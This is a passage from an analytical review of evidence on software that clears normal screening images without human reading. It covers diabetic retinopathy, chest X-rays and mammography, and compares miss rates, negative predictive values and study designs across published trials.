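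In 2007, Philip and colleagues published a test of this approach on 14,406 images from 6,722 consecutive patients. Their reference standard classed 62.5% of the patients as having gradable images and no retinopathy.

| | Software | Human first-level graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any retinopathy or ungradable images | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Specificity | 67.4% | 95.3% |
| Sensitivity for disease needing closer observation or referral | 97.9% | 99.1% |

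From these figures, the software would have cleared about 46% of patients, and about one in 13 of those would have had some retinopathy or an ungradable image. That error rate is higher than in the cervical results, but the human graders' normal verdicts were wrong just as often. Most of the software's misses were mild disease that needed no treatment yet. The software did slightly worse than the graders on more serious disease, missing 2.1% of patients against their 0.9%. Comparing only how often normal verdicts were wrong would make the two seem equally safe, and comparing only sensitivity for any retinopathy would make the software seem safer.

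Scotland's screening collaborative asked for a larger audit before introducing the software. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, ran the software on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients. Two regional programmes had already graded these patients by hand, and clinical experts arbitrated. The audit could therefore look for missed disease before any patient depended on the software's decision.

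Scotland has used the software nationally since 2011 (The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes*) or 2012 (WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*). WHO reports that the software clears about 40% of patients, who return for screening in one or two years, and people grade the rest. This has helped the programme cope with a 3% to 5% annual rise in the number of people with diabetes.

*Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024) describes iGradingM, the existing software, as safe, cost-effective and robust. The researchers used national data from 179,944 patients to develop a possible successor based on deep learning, which they compared with iGradingM. In 2026 The Ophthalmologist still presented Scotland's older, rules-based system as the British example of automated grading and AI-based systems as a future development. The UK National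 Screening Committee (2021) considered adding automated grading to diabetic eye screening, and returned to the question in *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026).

### How IDx-DR differs

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy in primary care. If the images are good enough, the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist for more than mild retinopathy or recommends screening again in 12 months. Nobody has to interpret the images first. IDx-DR therefore decides difficult cases as well as easy ones, and leaves a case undecided only when the images are not good enough.

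In the main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. The Scottish software had a higher sensitivity for serious disease and a much lower specificity. The two studies used different definitions of disease and different reference standards, so the figures are not directly comparable. But we would expect this difference, because false alarms have different consequences in the two programmes. A false alarm from IDx-DR sends a healthy person to a specialist, so its developers had to limit false alarms. In Scotland, a false alarm takes a grader a few moments to check, so the software can be set to raise many more of them to avoid missing disease.

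The safety case for IDx-DR also has to justify the positive results and show that the system handles borderline disease well, because no grader will see those patients. A safety case for the Scottish software has to justify only the "no disease" results.

### What made the safety argument easier

Both programmes had a narrow target, so each could define a miss clearly. AutoPap screened for two types of cancer and their precursors, and iGradingM for the early signs of one disease. But a narrow target also leaves gaps. A retinal photograph can show an eye disease unrelated to diabetes, which a human grader might notice by chance but a search for microaneurysms might not detect. MAVARIC's result for CIN2+ mostly reflects the more common squamous disease, so it is much less reassuring about the rarer adenocarcinoma.

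The diseases usually develop slowly, so repeated screening offers several chances to find them. Most precancerous changes in the cervix take years to become cancer, if they ever do, and at the time of MAVARIC, England invited women for screening every three or five years, depending on age. If release missed 3.1% of CIN2+ in each round and the misses were independent, it would miss the same woman's disease twice in a row about once in 1,000 times. Real misses are probably not independent, because whatever made a slide look normal may still be there next time. But a second test does add new evidence, because each cervical test collects new cells and worsening retinopathy usually produces more visible damage. Neither programme could rely on repeated screening to catch the occasional disease that developed quickly.

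The equipment was also relatively stable. FocalPoint scans the slides itself, so its manufacturer controls both the camera and the software. Pantanowitz and colleagues explain that thick, unevenly dried smears had hampered earlier attempts at automation, and that newer preparation methods spread the cells in a thin, more uniform layer. NeoPath's successors needed another FDA approval to use the machine on these newer slides, which they received in 2001. Scotland had less control because local centres took the photographs, but its software checked each image's quality before clearing it.

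Finally, both programmes kept enough readers to realistically take over if the machine failed. If a laboratory releases 25% of its slides and the machine breaks down, its readers have a third more work. In Scotland the increase would be about two-thirds, compared with almost 150% for a programme that releases 59.5% of cases. FocalPoint was recalled in 2018 for a fault of this kind. The machine might fail to start in rooms colder than 15°C, in which case it cleared nothing and people had to read the slides.

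## How well does the approach work for chest X-rays?

AutoPap and the Scottish retinal software each looked for the signs of one disease. A chest X-ray shows the lungs, heart, large blood vessels, ribs and spine, so software that clears it must rule out dozens of conditions. Some of these, such as a collapsed lung, can be emergencies. Many older patients have at least one that needs no treatment, such as an old rib fracture.

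### No agreed definition of "normal"

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) say that "normal" has no standard meaning for chest X-rays in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a review of the prospects for autonomous reporting in Britain. What counts as normal may differ between a healthy young adult and an older patient with chronic lung disease. After an operation, a reader has to separate the expected changes from those that need urgent attention. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

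One way round the problem is to define "normal" very strictly. AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?* describes a model from the company Lunit that treats any finding as abnormal, including a medical device or a badly positioned patient. Lunit's medical director for cancer screening said it was "actually impossible to define a single definition of what is normal". A strict definition makes each release safer but leaves fewer images to release, particularly in hospitals.

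### The Danish test of ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays as normal when it is highly confident and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on images that four hospitals around Copenhagen took in January 2020. Two thoracic radiologists labelled the images without seeing the software's answers, and a third settled disagreements.

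In a study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink deferred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (a sensitivity of 99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It released only 120 of the 429 normal images (28%), or 7.8% of all images in the study, and deferred the rest.

Altogether it released 130 images, 120 of them normal, so its NPV was 92%. This is lower than the figures for breast screening, but 72% of these patients had an abnormal image, so releasing everyone would have given an NPV of 28%. By the formula given earlier, the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 10% would give an NPV of 99.6%, or about one abnormal image in every 280 released.

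Nine of the ten misses were minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which a CT scan revealed five hours later. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) notes that the hospital's report had also called that X-ray normal, so releasing it would have been no worse than ordinary practice. But with only 130 releases, the study could easily have missed a rare, dangerous kind of error.

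Plesner and colleagues also compared the software with the hospitals' original reports, which had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. The comparison for any abnormality means very little, because a system that released 130 images at random would defer 91.5% of the abnormal ones and so would also score higher than the radiologists. Radiologists had to give a verdict on every image, and they may have left out minor findings on purpose. The critical findings are better evidence for the software, because random release would have let through about 52 of them and ChestLink let through one.

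### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

The group's second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), examined whether the software's mistakes are as serious as radiologists'. It used a different product, Annalise Enterprise CXR (AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*), and images from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. This time minor findings counted as normal, and 62.8% of the images were abnormal. *AI off-label tool can correctly exclude pathology chest radiographs* reports that several of the researchers had ties to the drug and device industries.

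The product did not come with a single score for release, so the manufacturer put its predictions for 85 findings on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole image, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The researchers then tried three thresholds. The last three columns are calculated from their results.

| Sensitivity | Normal images released | Abnormal images released | Release rate | NPV |
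|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% | 99.4% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% | 97% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% | 94% |

Going from the second threshold to the third is a bad bargain, because nearly a quarter of the additional images released are abnormal.

To compare how serious the mistakes were, the researchers loosened the threshold until the software missed as many abnormal images as the hospitals' reports had, 158 out of 1,231. A thoracic radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. A miss was "critical" if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked whether anyone had acted on the finding, or asked for further imaging.

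| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

At the same sensitivity, the software made nearly twice as many critical misses. Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's symptoms and history, which the software does not have. The software's score may also contribute, because it reflects how likely it is that something is wrong and gives no extra weight to findings that would be dangerous to miss.

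A safety case therefore cannot rest on the claim that the software makes no more errors than radiologists do. To bring its critical misses down to the radiologists' level, the researchers had to raise its sensitivity to 95.4%, at which it missed about 57 abnormal images. That cut total misses by 64% but critical misses by only about half. This suggests that a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of trivial errors than of serious ones, although the numbers are small and one person did the grading. Developers could instead set a separate, stricter threshold for each dangerous finding.

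Plesner argued that the hospitals could have released more than 20% of their X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. The comparison is between the software's misses and radiologists' misses over all images, but release changes the outcome only for the released ones. At the 98.0% threshold, the software would have released the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had noticed it and sent her for a CT scan. At the two stricter thresholds, the software would have deferred her case.

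### A Dutch test of two thresholds

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a Lunit product that scores ten abnormalities. They subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a "normality" score, although the product was not designed or certified for this use. Three chest radiologists classified 1,670 images taken at two hospitals in October 2016.

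| Among the released images | Conservative threshold | Manufacturer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |
| Total released | 314 | 753 |

At the conservative threshold, the NPV was 81% when the researchers counted all abnormalities, 94% when they counted only the clinically relevant ones, and 98% when they counted only the urgent and critical ones. Marketing material could cite any of these figures as the NPV. The manufacturer's threshold, intended for finding disease, would have more than doubled the release rate, but about one in 18 of the additional releases had an urgent finding.

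Only one of the four urgent misses at the conservative threshold was clearly serious. It was a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had classed as urgent and a CT scan confirmed. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the software missed it because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. This kind of miss differs from uncertainty about a faint shadow. If a disease is not on the software's list, low scores for everything on the list are weak evidence that the disease is absent, and moving the threshold may not help.

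Schalekamp and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that radiologists would miss about as many urgent findings as the AI, but they did not test this. They also chose the conservative threshold using the same images they used to measure its performance, so a new hospital should expect somewhat worse results.

### Who decides what counts as a miss

Patients in general practice are usually healthier than those in hospital, so the approach should work better there. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 images from health centres in Oulu, Finland. It released 1,701 (17.8%), with nine misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in lung density and one small collection of fluid around a lung. The NPV was 99.5%.

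That figure depends heavily on a second review of the cases where the software and the original reports disagreed. The original reports described an abnormality in 156 of the released images. Two radiologists reviewed these and decided that 147 of the findings were insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. Counting all 156 as errors would have given an NPV of 91%. Many of the radiologists' decisions were reasonable, as the findings included healed fractures and small scars. But they also classed findings visible only from the side as insignificant because the software could not yet analyse side views, even though such findings could still matter to the patient.

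The review was also one-sided because the radiologists re-examined images that the software had called normal and the original report had called abnormal, but not those that the software had deferred. The review therefore removed trivial findings from the software's misses but left them among its successes, which inflates the software's sensitivity of 99.8%. The study had no outside funding, but Oxipit collaborated on it, one of the researchers worked for Oxipit, and the company's language software sorted the original reports.

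*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,654 chest X-rays requested by GPs at two NHS trusts in England over six weeks. Behold.ai's software classed 930 (20%) as normal with high confidence. Radiologists found abnormalities in 36 of these, so 96% of the software's normal results were correct (its negative predictive value, or NPV). They judged none of the 36 clinically significant. Every author worked for Behold.ai or held its stock or options.

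Nine of the 36 were poor-quality images, including three that cut off the top of the lungs. The radiologists saw no disease in them, but neither they nor the software could have seen a tumour in the missing part. One radiologist did 84% of the checks and knew that the software had cleared every image under review, which may have encouraged agreement. Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that an earlier study of the company's algorithm found four critical misses, including two lung masses, among 584 images it had classified as normal with high confidence.

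The software issued reports by itself, but radiologists then read every cleared image, 99.3% of them within 24 hours. The trusts were therefore not releasing cases in the sense used here. A miss would usually have led to a corrected report the next day.

The studies also differ on which findings matter. Fluid around the lung is on Behold.ai's list of potentially serious findings, but Keski-Filppula and colleagues thought a small amount had little clinical relevance. The Dutch radiologists called an enlarged heart clinically relevant, while the Moscow health department classes it as insignificant in its rules. Whether the same set of released images passes could therefore depend on the country.

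### Half a million check-ups in Moscow

The largest prospective study took place in Moscow between May and September 2024. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, ran three Russian products on 575,549 chest images from preventive check-ups. The products classed 54.8% as normal. Radiologists reported all the images as usual, so the software did not influence patients' care. The study was part of a wider experiment ordered by the city government, and the city health department's own research centre led the study.

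Expert reviews found 411 abnormal images among the 315,491 that the software had cleared, and 290 of them were clinically significant. The study reports those 290 as 0.05% of all examinations. They are 0.09% of the cleared images, or about one in 1,090.

The developers had set all three products to a sensitivity of 100%, but the products still missed 290 significant findings, which shows that a perfect score on test data guarantees little. *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025) examines the misses. Of these, 188 were patches of dense lung tissue, which can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis, and 78 were small round shadows, 12 of them larger than a centimetre.

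Of the 188 patients with dense patches, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory illness and should have had a diagnostic X-ray, which would have kept them out of the automated check-up stream. As with the skin lesions that DERM should never have assessed, the failure began before the software analysed the image. In nine other patients, the software had correctly flagged the same problem on an earlier X-ray but did not take that result into account. The patient's history or earlier images contained useful information in 68% of the significant misses.

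A second product could check the first, with an image released only if both classify it as normal. *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 411 missed images. The second check caught 130 of them, but only 74 of the 290 significant ones (26%). Two products were used for the second check, and one of them caught none of the 53 images it received. Products trained for the same task evidently tend to miss the same things, so a safety case cannot treat their miss rates as independent and multiply them.

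### The newest prospective evidence

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long "silent trial", in which the software ran in the background without affecting care. The trial covered 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites and used a version of the Annalise product from the second Danish study. The software classed 12,422 images (20%) as normal, with a sensitivity of 97% and an NPV of 94%.

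Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. Storey and colleagues give the rate as 0.05%, again dividing by all the images. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the images the software would have released.

A radiologist had reported the finding in each of these 31 cases, so the count directly measures what patients would have lost. If the hospitals had released all 12,422 images, they would have lost one significant finding for every 400 readings saved, a much higher rate than a reader would expect from "0.05%".

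AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparable study of ChestLink in Birmingham, presented in 2024. The software cleared 9,821 of 82,761 images, and 15 of those it cleared had clinically significant findings. The table shows each study's misses as a share of released images. It uses each study's own definition of "serious", or the nearest equivalent.

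| Study | Patients | Release rate | Serious misses | Rate among released images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schalekamp and colleagues, conservative threshold | Dutch hospitals | 19% | 4 | 1 in 79 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Danish hospitals | 9% | 1 | 1 in 130 |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | Finnish health centres | 18% | 9 | 1 in 189 |
| Storey and colleagues | NHS hospitals | 20% | 31 | 1 in 400 |
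| AuntMinnie (Birmingham) | NHS inpatients and outpatients | 12% | 15 | 1 in 655 |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Moscow check-ups | 55% | 290 | 1 in 1,090 |
| Smith and colleagues | English GP patients | 20% | 0 | 0 in 930 |

The two highest rates come from the studies in which three specialists set the reference standard for every image. The British hospital studies looked for misses only where a routine report disagreed with the software, so their counts are minimums, as in the German mammography study. The difference may also reflect healthier patients or looser definitions of "serious". The Dutch and Danish rates are based on only five misses combined. Still, it would be unwise to treat the lower rates as if they came from the same kind of test.

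### What the pooled evidence adds

The rapid evidence assessment *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, published in January 2026, combined 11 studies. It found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical use. But it rated the certainty of its evidence as low. It considered five of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and only two were prospective. Its authors come mainly from the Moscow centre, and they rely most on their own study.

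The pooled specificity deserves little weight. The assessment gives the Moscow study a specificity of 100% by assuming that all 260,058 deferred images were abnormal, but three products tuned to catch everything almost certainly raised some false alarms. It gives the earlier Behold.ai study a specificity of 98.3%, although that software cleared only 24.9% of the normal images. Correcting these figures would lower the expected savings more than the expected safety.

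At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, software cleared 71.5% of 1.3 million X-rays with a sensitivity of 96.2%, and about one in 1,250 of the cleared images was abnormal. In an Indian study of a million X-rays, the system cleared 99.8%, and 99.9% of the cleared images were normal. But it missed a third of the abnormal images (1,011 of 3,033). Only 0.3% of all the images were abnormal, so if the system had cleared every image, 99.7% of the cleared images would still have been normal.

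The assessment also predicts that checking each image with two products would "completely mitigate clinically significant errors". In the Moscow centre's own test, the second product removed only a quarter of these errors.

### ChestLink since its certification

ChestLink received its European CE mark in March 2022, which allowed Oxipit to sell it for reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). It was the first autonomous product of its kind to receive the mark. Most public evidence of its use comes from Oxipit itself.

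Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* says the software can report 40% of healthy patients' X-rays at a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania. In June 2025, Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* described a large clinic in Vilnius, taking over 2,700 chest X-rays a month, where AI autonomously reports "up to 80%" of the routine, healthy ones. The 80% figure is far above the 28% in Denmark and the 36% in Finland, and above the 10% to 55% range that Keski-Filppula and colleagues give for the product's earlier tests. The Vilnius clinic's patients may be younger and healthier, or the company may have changed the software or its threshold. If it changed the threshold, the Danish and Finnish miss rates no longer apply.

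Elsewhere adoption has been more cautious. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot of ChestLink at Norway's Vestre Viken health trust. A hospital in Cyprus compared three suppliers and chose Oxipit's tools, but to draft reports semi-autonomously (AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*). The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in a deal due to close in March 2026 (AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*), which could give ChestLink a much larger market.

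### Where radiologists stand

The argument for release in Britain starts with reporting delays. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. The Royal College of Radiologists has called for investment in technology to relieve the pressure, and its president has urged the country to "urgently embrace" AI. However, support for AI in general does not imply support for release. In a College survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

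Faster reports may also help patients less than the argument assumes. In the LungIMPACT trial at five NHS trusts, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with AI and 46 without (UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*). Release could still help by reducing the total work, which the trial did not test. The trial also suggests how long a false "normal" can delay a diagnosis. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 177 days for the diagnosis when both the AI and the radiologist had judged the X-ray normal, compared with 38 days when both had judged it abnormal.

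Nash and colleagues raise objections that concern radiologists more than patients. If AI takes the normal images, every remaining case is harder, which may tire readers and increase their errors. Readers who rarely see a normal chest may lose confidence in calling one normal, and trainees may never gain that confidence. They suggest mixing some cleared images back into the workload. In a survey described by ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), most thoracic radiologists did not think newer AI that writes full reports was reliable enough to replace their own reporting, though writing a full report is harder than recognising a normal image.

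For now, British hospitals cannot legally let AI report chest X-rays alone, because radiation safety regulations require a human to sign off each report, according to Nash and colleagues. They favour changing the rules once the profession has agreed on a definition of "normal", and propose that any autonomous tool should first be shown to meet the College's standards for human reporters. Given the second Danish study, that test should compare critical misses separately.

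## How well does it work for breast screening?

Doctors read a screening mammogram mainly to look for cancer, and a biopsy normally settles whether it is there. A chest X-ray, by contrast, can show dozens of conditions, and doctors disagree about which matter. Breast screening is also where researchers have come closest to testing release in a controlled trial.

### How programmes judge their own reading

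Double reading exists because each radiologist finds some cancers that the other misses, but nearly all of the extra work is reading healthy women's mammograms. Most recalls are false alarms. In the nationwide German PRAIM study, only about 15% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. A method that finds more cancers by recalling many more women is not clearly an improvement, so trials report detection and recall rates together.

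Neither figure counts the cancers that everyone missed. A programme has to wait for those to appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the preceding mammogram. Interval cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening, so a rise in their number, which takes about two years to show, would be strong evidence that a new way of reading mammograms harms women.

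### Why one disease and low prevalence help

Like cervical and retinal screening, breast screening has a single target, so a miss is easy to define. A miss occurs when the system releases the case of a woman who has breast cancer.

Low prevalence helps because the risk among released cases depends on the risk among all cases. In the Spanish trial described below, the odds of cancer among released women were about one-fifteenth of the odds among all women screened. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, that leaves cancer in about one of every 1,800 released. In the first ChestLink study, 72% of the Danish hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. Software that sorted those patients equally well would leave an abnormality in about one of every seven released cases.

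The drawback is that misses are rare even in large trials, so the estimates of how often they happen are imprecise.

### The AITIC trial

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, report on 31,301 women who attended screening in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design of the trial, called AITIC. The women were 50 to 71 years old, and the programme offers them routine screening every two years. Ordinary digital mammography was used for 17,333 women. The other 13,968 had tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into images of thin slices of the breast.

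The trial handled every examination in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara first gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
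| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy released 19,917 examinations (63.6%). Two radiologists also read these examinations, because the standard strategy covered everyone. As a result, no woman was cleared by the software alone, and the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed by releasing those examinations.

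The AI strategy would count as non-inferior to double reading, meaning not unacceptably worse, if detection was at most 5% lower and recall at most 5% higher in relative terms. These margins were set in advance. Detection was 15.2% higher, with a plausible range of 6.6% to 24.4%, so the strategy met that margin. But recall was 14.8% higher, with a range of 9.0% to 20.6%. Even the lowest figure in that range is outside the margin, so the strategy did not match double reading on every main outcome. The published percentages imply about 220 additional recalls, about 190 of them of women without cancer.

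Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the approach "may be safe and effective". The researchers claim only that the results show it is feasible, which is the better description.

The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells still confined to the place where they arose. Based on the totals, that is about 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more carcinomas in situ. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the woman, and finding them exposes her to unnecessary treatment, so nearly half of the net gain in detection is of uncertain value.

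### What release lost and what assistance gained

The rise from 198 cancers to 228 combines the effects of two unrelated changes. Under the AI strategy, people no longer read the low-risk examinations, and they had help reading the others. The published counts are enough to separate the two effects.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found in the 19,917 released examinations | 11 | 0 | −11 |
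| Cancers found in the 11,384 deferred examinations | 187 | 228 | +41 |
| All examinations | 198 | 228 | +30 |

The strategy released examinations containing 11 cancers that two radiologists had found. In the deferred examinations, assisted reading found 54 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, but missed 13 that they had found. The extra recalls must also have come from the deferred examinations, because the strategy cannot recall a woman whose examination it has released.

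If Córdoba had adopted only the release of low-risk examinations and read the others as before, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a fall of 5.6%, which is outside the trial's 5% margin. If it had instead used AI help for the high-risk examinations and ordinary double reading for the others, it would have found 239. The case for release therefore rests on the time it saves. In this trial, it saved 39,834 readings with 11 fewer cancers found, or about 3,600 readings saved for each cancer not found.

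Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the programme would otherwise do. A service with enough radiologists has little reason to accept the loss, but one that is months behind may delay more diagnoses by having its radiologists read healthy women's examinations. An intermediate option is to have one radiologist read each low-risk examination. The programme would then have needed 42,685 readings, 32% fewer than standard, and would probably have found most of the 11 missed cancers.

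Other studies support this division into a loss and a gain. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Córdoba unit had already tried AI assistance while two radiologists still read every examination. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, reports that the unit detected 9.0 cancers per 1,000 with assistance and 5.8 without, and that recall was 6.1% with assistance and 5.4% without. Detection and recall therefore both rose even though the unit had released nobody, but the study compared different groups of women, so something besides the software may explain part of the change.

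The review includes a simulation of release without assistance by Dahlblom and colleagues, using 14,772 tomosynthesis examinations from Malmö, Sweden. They chose a threshold that would release about half of the examinations and left the original double reading of the others unchanged. Cancer detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 examinations, a loss of six cancers, and recall fell from 3.6% to 2.8%. We would expect both to fall when nobody looks at half of the images.

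Sossavi and colleagues conclude that triage reduces work without compromising sensitivity. But their triage category combines systems that only release cases, systems that also recall women automatically, and one trial, MASAI, in which a radiologist read every examination. The pooled result therefore provides little evidence about systems that only release cases.

### The risk in the released group

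The software released 19,917 examinations, 11 of which had known cancers. That is 0.55 per 1,000, or about one in 1,800. In the whole cohort, the two strategies together found 252 cancers, or 8 per 1,000. The software deferred 241 of those 252, a sensitivity of 95.6%, and released 64% of the women without a known cancer. This is far better than releasing women at random.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, a difference between the two types of image that the average does not show. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports workload reductions of 62.1% for mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, from which we can estimate how many examinations of each type the software released.

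| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Examinations released | about 10,760 | about 9,150 |
| Known cancers among them | 2 | 9 |
| Known cancers per 1,000 released | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| The same as a ratio | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Plausible range | 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 540 |

The estimated rate is five times as high for tomosynthesis as for mammography. If release were equally risky for both, nine or more of the 11 cancers would have fallen in the tomosynthesis group only about one time in 60, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The software may be worse at tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may see more in the slices and so have found more of the cancers that the software had released, in which case mammography would have had similar misses that nobody noticed.

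Nearly all of the gain in detection came from mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000, or about 28 cancers, and recall rose by 1.3 percentage points. In tomosynthesis both stayed about the same. Nine tomosynthesis cancers were lost to release and the net gain was perhaps two, so assisted reading of the deferred examinations must have found about 11 more than standard reading did. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the trial's overall figures.

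Results from elsewhere vary. In the Malmö simulation, release missed about one cancer per 1,200 examinations, even though it covered a smaller share of them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a more favourable study from Norway, in which Moshina and colleagues applied a commercial system to 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. The proposed rule would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Going from two readers to one saves only 50%, so a cut that large would leave many examinations without any reader. If screening there finds 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the rule would miss about seven among 21,500 released examinations, or one in roughly 3,000.

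The Norwegian system scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting interval cancers among the cases it was supposed to find. Giving it the women's earlier images made no significant difference, which is a little surprising because radiologists value comparison with earlier images and developers often build it in. But this was a retrospective study, and the 2.7% leaves out interval cancers, as does the AITIC count.

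Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports another comparison of the two image types, in which AI rated 58.2% of mammography and 68.1% of tomosynthesis examinations as low risk. The NPV was about 99.8% to 99.9% for both, which means one or two cancers per 1,000 women rated low risk. That is two to four times the rate in Córdoba, although AITIC's NPV was only slightly higher, at 99.94%.

### The cancers that neither strategy found

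As in the German study, the count of cancers among released examinations leaves out any that the radiologists also missed, so the true number is at least 11.

Standard reading found 11 cancers in the released group, but how many it missed depends on how good radiologists are at finding this kind of cancer. In the deferred group, it found 187 of the 241 known cancers, or 78%. At that rate, the released group would have contained about 14. But most of the 11 were subtle, and cancers that software rates as harmless may often look harmless to radiologists too. If radiologists found only half of the cancers in the released group, it contained 22.

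The hidden cancers hardly affect a comparison with current practice, because double reading misses them too. But they do affect what a programme can tell a woman about her own result. The figure of one in 1,800 covers only cancers that radiologists would have caught, so her chance of having cancer after a release is higher.

The trial also cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies. When either strategy found a cancer, doctors could diagnose and treat it, so it could not appear later as one the other had missed. Following the released women for two years would still be worthwhile because it would show how many cancers both strategies missed.

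### Why MASAI does not settle the question

The MASAI trial in Sweden had a stronger design and did count interval cancers. It randomly assigned women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and followed them for two years. ecancer reports the results.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
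| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
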